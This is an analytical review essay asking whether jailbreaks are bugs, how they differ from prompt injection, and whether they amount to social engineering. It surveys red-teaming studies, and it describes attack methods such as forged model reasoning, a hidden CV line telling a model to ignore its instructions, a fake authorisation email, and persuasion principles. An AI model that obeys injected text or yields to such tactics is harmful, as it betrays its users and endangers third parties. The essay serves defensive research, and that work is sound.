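0DIN, the bounty company, runs its catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new model. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

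The company describes 11 as a minimum because Anthropic withdrew Fable before testing was complete. That makes the last fall, of 88%, hard to compare with the 30% fall before it. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or the standard for "worked". 0DIN also pays for jailbreaks and sells a tool that scans for them, so it benefits from the message that old attacks still succeed, though it credits Anthropic with real progress. The count is most useful for checking whether Anthropic has dealt with known attacks, and it can't show how many unknown ones remain.

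In *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested new combinations of known techniques. They collected 67 building blocks, such as personas, encodings and fixed follow-up messages, mostly from public sources. They adapted these instead of copying them because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of widely shared prompts. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

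FAR.AI first tested each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. If a combination succeeded on at least half of a subject's requests, FAR.AI tested it on a second set of 24. If it again succeeded on at least half, FAR.AI tested it on the full set of 72 and applied its three-quarters threshold for a universal jailbreak.

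| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the tester | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

About one in 16 random combinations worked on Grok, compared with more than three quarters of the tester's combinations. The cost figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would really cost. For the two models that resisted the attacks, the figure is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

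Timm and colleagues tested only fixed attacks, not those that adapt to the model's responses, which were the most successful kind in Franco's study. This, along with the strict standard for a universal jailbreak, explains why they found none for Fable 5, even though it gave 620 harmful answers to Franco's attacks. The automatic judge also missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample checked by hand, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. The researchers did not check whether the dangerous answers were accurate.

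*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the gaps are "fixable" because every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 support this, since their developers had each spent more than a year building several layers of safeguards. But a developer that closes one gap may leave others open. Ten of the tester's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, although the newer model did no better in the other four subjects.

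### Is ordinary software any different?

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. It aims to find the serious ones before criminals do and to make them harder to find. According to Davies's talk, the time needed to find a jailbreak for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, which suggests that developers can make the task much harder. Wolf and colleagues' theorem partly supports Anthropic's pessimism about making the models themselves fully robust.

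The fact that no model is perfectly robust doesn't by itself show that jailbreaks aren't bugs, because ordinary software always has flaws too. People assume that even the latest version of a phone's operating system has undiscovered vulnerabilities, but they still call them bugs and expect the manufacturer to fix them. The element of chance in jailbreaks doesn't show this either, since some ordinary bugs appear only once in thousands of runs, when two parts of a program happen to act in the wrong order.

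The better reason for treating jailbreaks differently from bugs is that a fix is harder to confirm. Engineers can usually trace even an intermittent bug to its cause, and once they repair it, that fault is gone. They have also proved that some small programs match a precise written specification. No comparable specification exists for "refuse harmful requests", so a developer couldn't prove that a model meets it even with unlimited time to study the weights.

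### Which senses of "bug" fit

Most jailbreaks reveal a bug in the broad sense, since the developer meant the model to refuse and it didn't. Training doesn't excuse the behaviour it produced, because the developer chose the training.

If a bug means a mistake in the code, most jailbreaks don't reveal one, but some do. It is an ordinary engineering fault if a filter checks an encoded message without decoding it first, when the model behind the filter can read the encoded text. The developer can add the decoding step and check that it runs. Training can contain similar mistakes, such as harmful requests accidentally paired with helpful answers.

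Engineers also distinguish a mistake in carrying out a design from a flaw in the design itself. A lock that anyone can open with a coin has a design flaw, however well it was fitted. Competing objectives are a design flaw too, since Wei and colleagues argue that a model would remain open to attack even if the usual training were carried out perfectly. Mismatched generalisation is harder to classify, because a missing language or encoding looks like an oversight that more examples could correct, but no list of examples can cover every way of asking.

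Calling a jailbreak a "bug" is most misleading when it implies that a fix will be complete. A company that says it has fixed a jailbreak may have blocked one prompt, made a class of attacks succeed less often, or corrected a fault in a filter. Customers could tell which if the company published how often the original attack and reworded versions of it succeeded before and after the change, and how many harmless requests the new safeguard blocks.

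## Whether prompt injection and jailbreaking are one category

Engineers sort software flaws into classes partly because flaws of the same class tend to share a remedy. Many people group jailbreaking with prompt injection, in which a model treats untrusted text as instructions. People have mixed up the two names from the start. Among the early users Inie and colleagues interviewed, more called their activity prompt injection than jailbreaking.

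Willison (2024), who coined "prompt injection" in September 2022, objected to treating the two as one category in a post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. In his account, prompt injection is an attack on an application that combines its developer's trusted instructions with untrusted text from someone else and gives both to the model as a single input. The attack succeeds if the untrusted text overrides the developer's instructions. He describes jailbreaking as an attack on the model's own restrictions, which can happen even when the user wrote the entire input.

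### One of each, and one that is both

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an example of prompt injection without jailbreaking. A recruiter's system tells a model to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, then adds each candidate's CV. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Approving candidates is part of the model's job, so no safeguard prevents it from doing so. The candidate has broken the recruiter's rule without having access to the system.

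A user can jailbreak a chatbot without prompt injection, for example by asking it to play a character without rules and getting it to explain how to make a poison. The user is the attacker and receives the instructions. The people at risk aren't part of the conversation, and the chatbot has broken a rule set by the company that made the model.

A third example, from Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024), is both prompt injection and jailbreaking. A website asks visitors to describe themselves and instructs a model to recommend a book for the person described. One visitor instead types an instruction to threaten the president. If the model goes on recommending books, the injection has failed. If it stops recommending books but refuses to write a threat, the injection has worked but the jailbreak has not. If it writes the threat, both have worked. Learn Prompting presents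 the example simply as prompt injection.

| | Character without rules | Hidden line in a CV | Threat on the book site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who attacks | The user | An outsider whose text the model reads | The user |
| Who is harmed | Third parties | The recruiter and the other candidates | The president and the website |
| Whose rule is broken | The model developer's | The recruiter's | Both the model developer's and the website's |

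A jailbreaker reads the forbidden answer, but an outsider who hijacks someone else's assistant usually wants that person not to notice. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports on a contest with this goal. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and every model failed at least some of the time.

Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) describes a real case that involved no forbidden content. The company uses AI models to check the programs that customers run on its network, and in March 2026 it found programs containing hidden instructions meant to sway those models. It then planted similar comments in 100 programs it knew to be malicious or abusive. With one of the cheaper models it tested, as few as 20 comments cut the detection rate from 90% to 67%. A model that wrongly passes a program hasn't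 written anything that a usage policy prohibits, so training it to refuse harmful requests wouldn't have helped.

### How one specialist changed his mind

Sander Schulhoff runs Learn Prompting and the HackAPrompt competitions, in which people try to trick models. When he wrote a paper on the first competition, he couldn't find agreed definitions of prompt injection and jailbreaking, so he went by what he took to be common usage. He thought of prompt injection as tricking a model into doing something bad, and of jailbreaking as the kind of prompt injection that tricks a chatbot into breaking its maker's terms of service.

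A discussion on X changed Schulhoff's view. Riley Goodside, who had first publicised prompt injection in 2022, presented an attack that used invisible text. Pliny the Prompter, a well-known jailbreaker, questioned whether it was prompt injection, and Willison explained how he separated the two terms. Schulhoff now defines prompt injection as overriding the developer's instructions in a prompt, and jailbreaking as bypassing the model's safety mechanisms.

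His earlier definitions classified attacks by their result, which makes prompt injection and jailbreaking hard to tell apart. Learn Prompting acknowledges that either attack can produce hate speech or instructions for a bomb. His new definitions classify attacks by what the attacker had to overcome, so they can distinguish the CV example from the poison example.

Schulhoff goes too far, though, when he adds that jailbreaking involves no developer instructions. Commercial chatbots usually have a system prompt. When someone types a "Do Anything Now" prompt into ChatGPT, OpenAI's software joins that untrusted text to OpenAI's trusted text. If joining the two were enough to make an injection, almost every jailbreak of a commercial chatbot would also be one. The distinction works better if the untrusted text must also override an instruction in the trusted text. Rao and colleagues give the example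 of a user who got a Spanish translation service to produce "Hello" in Hindi. They call this a jailbreak, but on that reading it is an injection and not a jailbreak.

Some cases remain mixed even then. For example, a developer may train a model not to discuss weapons and also put that rule in the system prompt. Anyone who gets past the rule has both overridden an instruction and bypassed the training.

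### Which term contains the other?

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models. It defines injection broadly, as input that alters a model's behaviour in unintended ways, so it treats jailbreaking as the kind of injection that makes a model disregard its safety rules. A general guide from the NCSC uses a similarly broad definition and lists offensive content as one possible result of an injection, but David C, writing for the same agency, uses a narrower one.

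The broad definition suits a security team that has to screen all incoming text, whatever its purpose. But "prompt injection" then covers nearly every attack made with words, so the team needs another term for attacks placed in a document such as a CV.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning divides them by route. Direct attacks come from the person using the model, and indirect ones arrive in material that the model reads. NIST also calls the indirect kind "agent hijacking", an agent being a model that can take actions such as sending email. The route reflects what the attacker controls, which affects how they can work. A user can see each refusal and try again, while an attacker who writes a web page may never learn what the model did with it. But the route doesn't determine whose rule is broken. The poison question and the Hindi translation are both direct, but only the first involves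 a safety restriction.

*Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs Track 1* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reverses OWASP's classification and calls prompt injections "a specialized subset of jailbreak attacks". The paper's reason is that an injected prompt gets past content filters by misleading the model into treating it as a harmless instruction. This classification makes sense for the competition the paper reports on, which was organised in Singapore. Teams tried to draw out 85 undesirable behaviours, such as fraud and malicious software, so every attack was aimed at a safety restriction. But the classification doesn't hold in general, because the hidden line in the CV doesn't have to get past a content filter. The line wouldn't meet MITRE's definition of a jailbreak either, since nobody intended the model to withhold approvals.

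If injection has Willison's narrow meaning, neither category contains the other. The poison question is only a jailbreak, the CV is only an injection, and the book site is both.

Calling a jailbreak a prompt injection can mislead customers. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* covers a test of 15 models from five companies, in which attacks spread over several messages succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time. The researchers describe attackers who adopt personas, reframe refused requests and escalate gradually, which are all methods for a user talking to a model. A business that wanted an assistant to read its email could mistake these figures for the risk from hostile emails, which might be much higher or lower.

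### Why SQL injection has a remedy

The name "prompt injection" suggests a comparison with SQL injection. Suppose a website looks up customers by pasting the name a visitor enters into a database command. A visitor can enter characters that mark the end of the name, followed by a command of their own. The database receives one string of text, cannot distinguish the visitor's part from the website's, and runs all of it.

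The remedy is a parameterised query. The website sends the database a command with a blank where the name should go, and the database works out the command's structure before filling in the blank. It then treats whatever the visitor types as a name, so if the visitor types a command, the database looks for a customer with that name and finds none. The protection doesn't rely on recognising attacks, so it works equally well against new ones.

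David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argues that language models have no place for a barrier between instructions and data. A database treats the two differently, but a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark some of the text as data, or train the model to prioritize instructions over data. Both make attacks harder, but neither guarantees that they will fail, because the marks and the data all feed into the same prediction. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. Blocking known phrases is an especially weak defence, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

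This last difficulty and the lack of a guarantee also apply to jailbreaks. David C's argument also complicates NVIDIA's use of the SQL comparison to blame the application, because the builder of an AI application can't remove the flaw completely, as the builder of a website can.

David C prefers to describe a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Since developers can't stop the model from being confused, they should limit what it can do when it is. He recommends a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading an email from a stranger would be unable to open private files until it had finished, because the stranger couldn't open them either.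 A hidden instruction in the email might still fool the model, but it would have little effect.

The rule doesn't help with the poison question. The user there isn't borrowing anyone's privileges and wants only the text of the answer, which the model can still give without access to files and email. This is the best practical reason to keep the terms apart. An application builder can limit the damage from injections by restricting what the model can reach, but preventing a jailbreak that only produces text depends on the model's training and the filters around it. The two problems overlap when users jailbreak an assistant that can open other customers' records, and there the same restriction helps.

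### A shared cause

The attacks could still exploit the same underlying weakness. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers the best evidence that some of them do.

A chatbot's software puts markers around each piece of text to identify its role, such as system prompt, user message, tool output, or the model's own reasoning. Some roles have more authority than others, as in OpenAI's chain of command. Ye and colleagues propose that models rely less on the markers than on how the text sounds, so text written in the style of a role gets that role's authority.

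The researchers tested this by adding forged reasoning to the user's message. For each of 313 harmful requests, another model wrote a passage that imitated the target model's private reasoning and ended with a decision to comply. Without the forgery, the six models tested complied with at most 4% of the requests. With it, three complied with more than 80%, and the three versions of GPT-5 complied with 17% to 52%.

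The method that jailbroke models in chat also worked as a prompt injection against agents. Ye and colleagues asked each model to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on every model except one, where it succeeded in 26%. Adding forged reasoning to the page raised the success rates to between 56% and 70%.

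Two further experiments suggest why. In the first, the researchers replaced plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as a rule allowing help with drugs if the user is wearing a green shirt. The absurd versions succeeded 60% of the time and the plausible ones 63%, so the quality of the argument made almost no difference. In the second, they had a model rephrase each forgery to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style. Average success fell from 61% to 10%. Willison wrote about the result in June 2026, calling the attacks "jailbreaks" and filing his post under both jailbreaking and prompt injection.

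Ye and colleagues also trained a simple detector to tell from the model's internal state which role's markers surrounded a passage. They trained it on identical passages of web text placed inside the markers for each of five roles, so it could learn only the effect of the markers. They then gave the model a conversation about gardening with everything marked as the user's words. The detector gave the passages that had originally been the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning, the same as when they were correctly marked.

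These ratings predicted which attacks would work. Among 626 attempts with forged reasoning, success rose from 9% for the forgeries the detector rated least like reasoning to 90% for those it rated most like it. For the agents, the researchers kept one hidden command and varied the text that introduced it, for example by claiming that the command came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2% to 70% as the command's internal representation more closely resembled that of a user's message.

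The internal measurements cover only four models, with 20 to 120 billion weights each, so larger commercial models may differ. But the restyling experiment doesn't depend on the detector, and it is strong evidence that style matters in both kinds of attack.

Even so, role confusion explains only some jailbreaks. Ye and colleagues note that chat jailbreaking is broader than prompt injection, and restrict their claims to jailbreaks that imitate a role with more authority. Writing a request in Base64 or asking the same question a thousand times doesn't imitate anyone. The two causes that Wei and colleagues identify, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, would produce jailbreaks even in a model that never confused roles.

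If a model could always identify the source of each piece of text, the hidden line in the CV would fail, because the model would recognise it as part of the CV. The request for a character without rules would be unaffected, because it comes from the user, who is entitled to ask for a role play. The model would still have to judge whether to answer.

A model that always identified the source of a text correctly might still be vulnerable to some injections. It could recognise a reassuring comment as part of a suspicious program and still treat the comment as true. This kind of deception is one reason some people describe prompt injection as social engineering.

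### Do the same models fail both tests?

If prompt injection and jailbreaking exploited a single weakness, models that resist one should generally resist the other. Gray Swan, a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 and uses it to test the two attacks separately. Gray Swan (2026) says it funds the public tests itself, though it also carries out private evaluations for AI developers.

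Early results hint at a difference between jailbreaking and prompt injection. On the misuse tests, a single attempt at jailbreaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon succeeded 5.7% of the time for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones, compared with 1.4% and 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's models had the best results on prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. But Neon, Argon and Carbon are different models, so these results compare companies more than they compare the two weaknesses.

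The percentages on the two tests aren't comparable, because the injection figures allow 15 attempts and the misuse figures allow only one. A 5.7% chance of success per attempt would grow to about 59% over 15 independent attempts. Only the order of the models on each test is informative.

The results at the bottom of the table suggest a common weakness. NVIDIA's openly released Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on injection, at 94.3%, and was also the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's November contest, where 11.4% of attempts succeeded. Gray Swan uses its contests to collect both jailbreaks and injections, so the second result may not measure misuse separately. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that injections succeeded 64.7% of the time against another open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

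Older models provide a closer comparison. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* reports that the July 2026 misuse tests found no universal jailbreak for either GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. The two models appear to differ widely on a Gray Swan injection test with 1,130 attacks. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives attack success rates within 15 attempts of 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5. These figures come from a comparison published by Anthropic, which had an interest in looking better than OpenAI. The models could also differ in how hard they are to jailbreak, even though the misuse tests found no universal jailbreak for either.

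A clear difference in ranking still wouldn't prove that the weaknesses are separate, because developers defend against the two attacks in different ways. In a test of Claude Opus 5 using a web browser, injections succeeded 3.70% of the time against the model alone. None succeeded in 129 scenarios once Anthropic added detectors that examine what the model reads and a classifier that reviews risky actions before they happen. Those additions would improve an injection score without affecting whether the model answers a question about nerve gas. Similar rankings wouldn't prove that the weaknesses are the same either, since a developer that works hard on one problem probably works hard on the other.

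An experiment on a single model would be more informative. Researchers could measure how often misuse jailbreaks succeed before and after training the model to resist only injections, using examples with no harmful content. If Ye and colleagues are right about the shared cause, jailbreaks that imitate a more authoritative role should become less effective, while role play and encoded requests should work about as well as before.

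## The case that jailbreaking is social engineering

A social engineer who calls an employee and poses as the IT department can get a password without finding a flaw in any program. The employee already has the password and a rule against giving it to strangers, and the caller supplies a reason to think the rule doesn't apply this time.

A model with refusal training is in a similar position, since it can produce the forbidden answer and the attacker looks for a message that gets it to do so. Social engineering is usually defined as manipulating people, so jailbreaking doesn't literally qualify. The case for including jailbreaks is that the method is the same even though the target isn't a person.

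### Seven ways to get agreement

Much of the research on persuading models uses seven principles that the psychologist Robert Cialdini set out to explain why people agree to requests. He is also one of the researchers behind Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, which summarises them:

- **Authority:** people defer to experts and officials. Nurses, for example, follow improper medical orders more often when a caller claims to be a physician.
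- **Commitment:** someone who has agreed to a small request tends to stay consistent by agreeing to a larger one.
- **Liking:** people prefer to help those who praise them or resemble them.
- **Reciprocity:** a favour creates a sense of debt. *Persuasion Index* (2026) includes concessions here, as when a negotiator gives way on one point and the other side feels obliged to do the same.
- **Scarcity:** a limited supply or a deadline makes people act sooner. Urgency belongs here.
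- **Social proof:** people copy what others like them are doing.
- **Unity:** people favour those who share their family, nationality or other identity.

Fraudsters often combine several of these. Someone who poses as the chief executive in an email and demands a payment within the hour uses both authority and scarcity.

Using one of these principles isn't always manipulation. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which examines how AI agents influence each other, doesn't count plain factual argument or accurately cited rules as persuasion, and it classifies threats as coercion. A real doctor who mentions her profession also relies on authority, but only an impostor's claim is comparable to social engineering.

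### Ordinary language and training to help

Many jailbreaks take only a few sentences of English and no access to the model's code or weights, whereas SQL injection takes some knowledge of database commands. Inie and colleagues argue that language models have made it possible for the first time to hack a computer without any particular knowledge of computing.

Help-desk employees make good targets partly because their job is to help people. Developers also train models to be helpful, which can make them comply when they shouldn't. *When helpfulness backfires* tested five leading models with medical requests that misrepresented how equivalent drugs relate to each other. The models had the knowledge to recognize the requests as illogical, but they complied with up to 100% of them. They rejected more of the requests when the prompt allowed them to, and after further training. An attacker can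 exploit the same tendency to comply, although going along with a false premise is different from revealing a dangerous secret.

Social engineers also rely on pretexts, invented situations that make a request seem legitimate. *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (2026) tested both pretexts and direct commands on a small medical model. The pretexts worked better, as they presumably would on help desk staff. The model complied with 29.0% of unaltered requests, 43.7% of those presented as a doctor's consultation and 53.1% of those presented as exam questions. Telling it to ignore its instructions, or that it had to answer, raised the rate to only about 32%, and neither increase was statistically significant.

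### How attackers describe their work

Some of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed talked about models much as a social engineer might talk about a target. One compared prompting to "writing directions for a human being" who is diligent but can't ask questions. Another described starting with a harmless question about paper clips and asking for a little more each time, which resembles the commitment principle.

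But persuasion and manipulation made up only one of the 12 strategies the researchers identified. The interviewees most often spoke of the model as a fortress with walls to get around, and next most often as an object to push. They rarely spoke of it as a person, although some of their metaphors suggested a captive or a servant.

The interviews also show that an attack that looks social can have another explanation. The participant who spoke of writing for a human being recommended addressing the model as a professor would address a class, which Inie and colleagues list as claiming authority. He said people speculated that this worked because bad questions tend to get bad answers in text from the internet. If so, the professor's style makes a good answer more likely without any deference to professors.

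### Forty techniques and 400 attempts

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran the first large experiment on the comparison in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science, including flattery, appeals to authority, time pressure and threats, and trained a model to rewrite harmful requests using each one.

They first tested GPT-3.5 on 42 requests, rewriting each one 20 times per technique, for 33,600 prompts in all. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a jailbreak. GPT-3.5 blocked all the plain requests. Logical appeals and endorsements from authorities were among the most effective techniques, succeeding more than 60% of the time on some subjects, while threats generally did worse. The success of logical appeals complicates the comparison with social engineering, since giving someone reasons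 isn't in itself deceptive.

A second test used 50 requests and five models. For each request, the researchers went through the 40 techniques up to ten times, stopping at the first success. They jailbroke Llama 2 and GPT-4 on 92% of the requests and GPT-3.5 on 94%.

These figures are based on up to 400 attempts per request. If each attempt independently had a 0.63% chance of success, the success rate after 400 attempts would be 92%. To find out how much persuasion contributed, a tester would have to try the same number of unpersuasive rewordings. Nguyen and colleagues allowed only five persuasive rewordings per request and had much less success with Llama 2, though they used a different judge.

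The attack didn't work on every company's models even then. With three passes through the techniques, Zeng and colleagues succeeded on 88% of requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude 1 or Claude 2.

### Persuasive prompts and neutral twins

*Call Me A Jerk* used a better comparison. Meincke and colleagues wrote a persuasive prompt for each of Cialdini's principles and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context. For authority, the persuasive version said that a famous AI developer had promised the model would help, and the control attributed the promise to someone with no knowledge of AI. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. They ran each combination of request, principle and version 1,000 times, for 28,000 conversations. On average, the model complied with 33.3% of the control prompts and 72.0% of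 the persuasive ones.

The follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which write out reasoning before they answer. The researchers asked about six regulated substances and ran each combination 500 times, for 126,000 conversations. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the models complied, first for the control prompt and then for the persuasive one.

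| Principle | Insult, 2025 | Lidocaine, 2025 | Six substances, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | 31.9 → 72.4 | 4.7 → 95.2 | 25 → 35 |
| Commitment | 18.8 → 100.0 | 0.7 → 100.0 | 47 → 83 |
| Liking | 28.3 → 49.6 | 99.9 → 99.6 | 19 → 26 |
| Reciprocity | 12.2 → 22.5 | 85.4 → 92.3 | 24 → 31 |
| Scarcity | 13.2 → 85.1 | 47.9 → 77.0 | 54 → 63 |
| Social proof | 90.4 → 95.8 | 1.0 → 17.5 | 57 → 76 |
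| Unity | 2.1 → 46.5 | 29.6 → 54.2 | 23 → 45 |
| All seven | 28.1 → 67.4 | 38.5 → 76.5 | 35.3 → 51.3 |

The seven control prompts in the lidocaine column all asked for the same thing without using the principle under test, yet compliance ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%. GPT-4o mini was evidently very sensitive to wording in general, so it is hard to know whether a persuasive prompt worked because of the principle or because of some other difference from its control. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles for a similar reason, since the effects depended heavily on how they worded each one.

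Commitment had the largest effect in 2026, but it also has the most obvious alternative explanation. In the published example, the control is the forbidden question alone, while the persuasive version first gets the model to answer an easier question about a related substance. The conversation then already contains a detailed answer of the kind the attacker wants, and models tend to continue patterns in the text before them. Attackers sometimes place examples of harmful answers before a request for the same reason. The result would therefore look the same whether or not anything like human consistency was involved.

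The 2026 experiment is still good evidence that social cues can matter. Persuasion raised compliance in all 21 pairings of a model with a persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. In the most dramatic case Knowledge at Wharton describes, Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance rose from 6% to 66% when the prompt attributed the question to a relative instead of a stranger.

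The researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, which let them measure changes in both directions. The average gain of 16 percentage points therefore applies to borderline requests. It doesn't show that flattery or a false title would add 16 points to the success rate of requests about a nerve agent.

### Do newer models still fall for it?

Persuasion had a much smaller effect in 2026 than in 2025. The two studies used different models, but they also used different requests, and the earlier study included the easy request for an insult. In some of the later conversations, the models' written reasoning identified the tactic, for example by noting that the user was trying to flatter them. Meincke and colleagues point out that people also become harder to persuade once they recognise a tactic.

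A larger experiment found much weaker effects. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026), in *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, gave 20 models multiple-choice decisions about patients in which someone had asked for something unsafe. They added pressures modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, such as an order from a superior, a deadline or a threat. Without pressure, the models chose an unsafe option 14.3% of the time. An order from a superior, the most effective pressure, raised this to 16.0%. Adding a short reminder to check or escalate unsafe requests had a larger effect, reducing the rate under orders to 9.6%.

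A persuader can try more arguments in a longer conversation. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models, arguing over five turns, could persuade other leading models to write essays they had refused to write, such as Holocaust denial. The attacking models came up with their own arguments, including that other AI systems accept such requests.

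None of these experiments measures how much a false title or a compliment helps against the strongest models of late 2026. The nearest evidence is Franco's test of persuasive rewording on Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but it had no neutral rewordings for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the persuasion contributed. The safest conclusion is that social cues affect how smaller recent models respond to borderline requests, and that their effect on the best-defended models is unknown.

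### Treating an AI agent like a member of staff

OpenAI applies the comparison mainly to prompt injection, which its *Understanding prompt injections* calls "a type of social engineering attack specific to conversational AI". Early injections could be bare commands on a web page. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), models became better at resisting these commands, so attackers turned to more convincing stories.

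The company cites an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It read like routine correspondence about a restructuring and claimed that the user's assistant was already authorised to look up an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. In a test where the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails, the attack worked half the time.

A filter has trouble with such an email because the text looks ordinary. To block it, the filter would have to detect that the authorisation was false, which OpenAI compares to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) builds a test on the same idea, using Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion to write injections meant to get an agent to click a button or link.

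OpenAI recommends asking what limits a human in the agent's position would need, and then building them into the software. It draws this lesson from customer service. A company that lets its staff give refunds knows that some customers will lie, and it can't rely on staff to catch every lie, so it also caps the refunds. If an employee can approve at most $50 at a time and 20 refunds a day, liars can't take more than $1,000 a day through that employee, no matter how convincing they are.

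For ChatGPT, OpenAI looks for combinations of a source and a sink. A source is a way for an outsider to influence the model, such as a stranger's email that it reads. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as sending data to a website. A safeguard called Safe Url protects the user even after an attacker has deceived the assistant. When it detects that the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer.

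David C's rule about privileges leads to a similar design, and neither helps when a user wants only the text of a forbidden answer. Two other controls that firms use on staff suit that problem better. Firms keep some secrets from employees who don't need them, much as Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations. They also tell employees to verify a caller's identity through a separate channel. A developer could check a doctor's credentials outside the conversation, so the answer wouldn't depend on how convincing the message sounded.

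OpenAI also uses the comparison to set expectations. In December 2025 it wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, was unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025). That may be right, but the comparison also suits a company selling agents, since few people blame an employer for every successful fraud. The Decoder called the comparison misleading, and some attacks, such as machine-generated strings, have no counterpart in attacks on people.

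### What the comparison predicts

If jailbreaking really is social engineering, messages that fool people should tend to fool models too. Researchers could test this by giving the same scripts, each paired with a neutral version, to help-desk employees in a simulation and to several models, then comparing which scripts gained the most over their neutral versions. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) does the model part of this test by rewriting each harmful request once for every principle of persuasion and comparing how different models respond. Omar and colleagues didn't compare models with clinicians. Meincke and colleagues noted that the effects in their 2025 study were about ten times as large as those typical of social science experiments, which suggests that GPT-4o mini wasn't responding quite as people do.

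If jailbreaking works like social engineering, the content of a deception should also matter more than its style. A con artist's story should still work when reworded, and it should fail if it makes no sense. Ye and colleagues found the opposite for forged reasoning, where absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones and a change of style removed most of the effect. This may not hold for flattery or false authority, but making the same two changes to Meincke and colleagues' prompts would test whether it does. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) gives another reason to doubt the comparison. It traces how persuasive text makes models answer factual questions wrongly, and finds a small set of internal components that respond to persuasive keywords. The study used only multiple-choice questions, so the mechanism may differ when a model writes freely.

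If jailbreaking is social engineering, teaching a model to resist one trick should help it resist others, just as an employee who has learned about fake IT calls may become suspicious of fake calls from the bank. A developer could test this by training a model to resist false authority and then trying flattery on it. As some evidence for this, Zeng and colleagues report that defences they designed against persuasion also helped against other kinds of jailbreak.

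If jailbreaking is social engineering, skilled and well-informed attackers should do better than clumsy ones. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, researchers had reasoning models try to jailbreak other models through conversation. When they used a non-reasoning model as the attacker instead, only four of 900 answers received the highest harm score. In the TRAP benchmark, small edits that mentioned the user's actual task had large effects, which resembles the way fraudsters tailor an email to its recipient.

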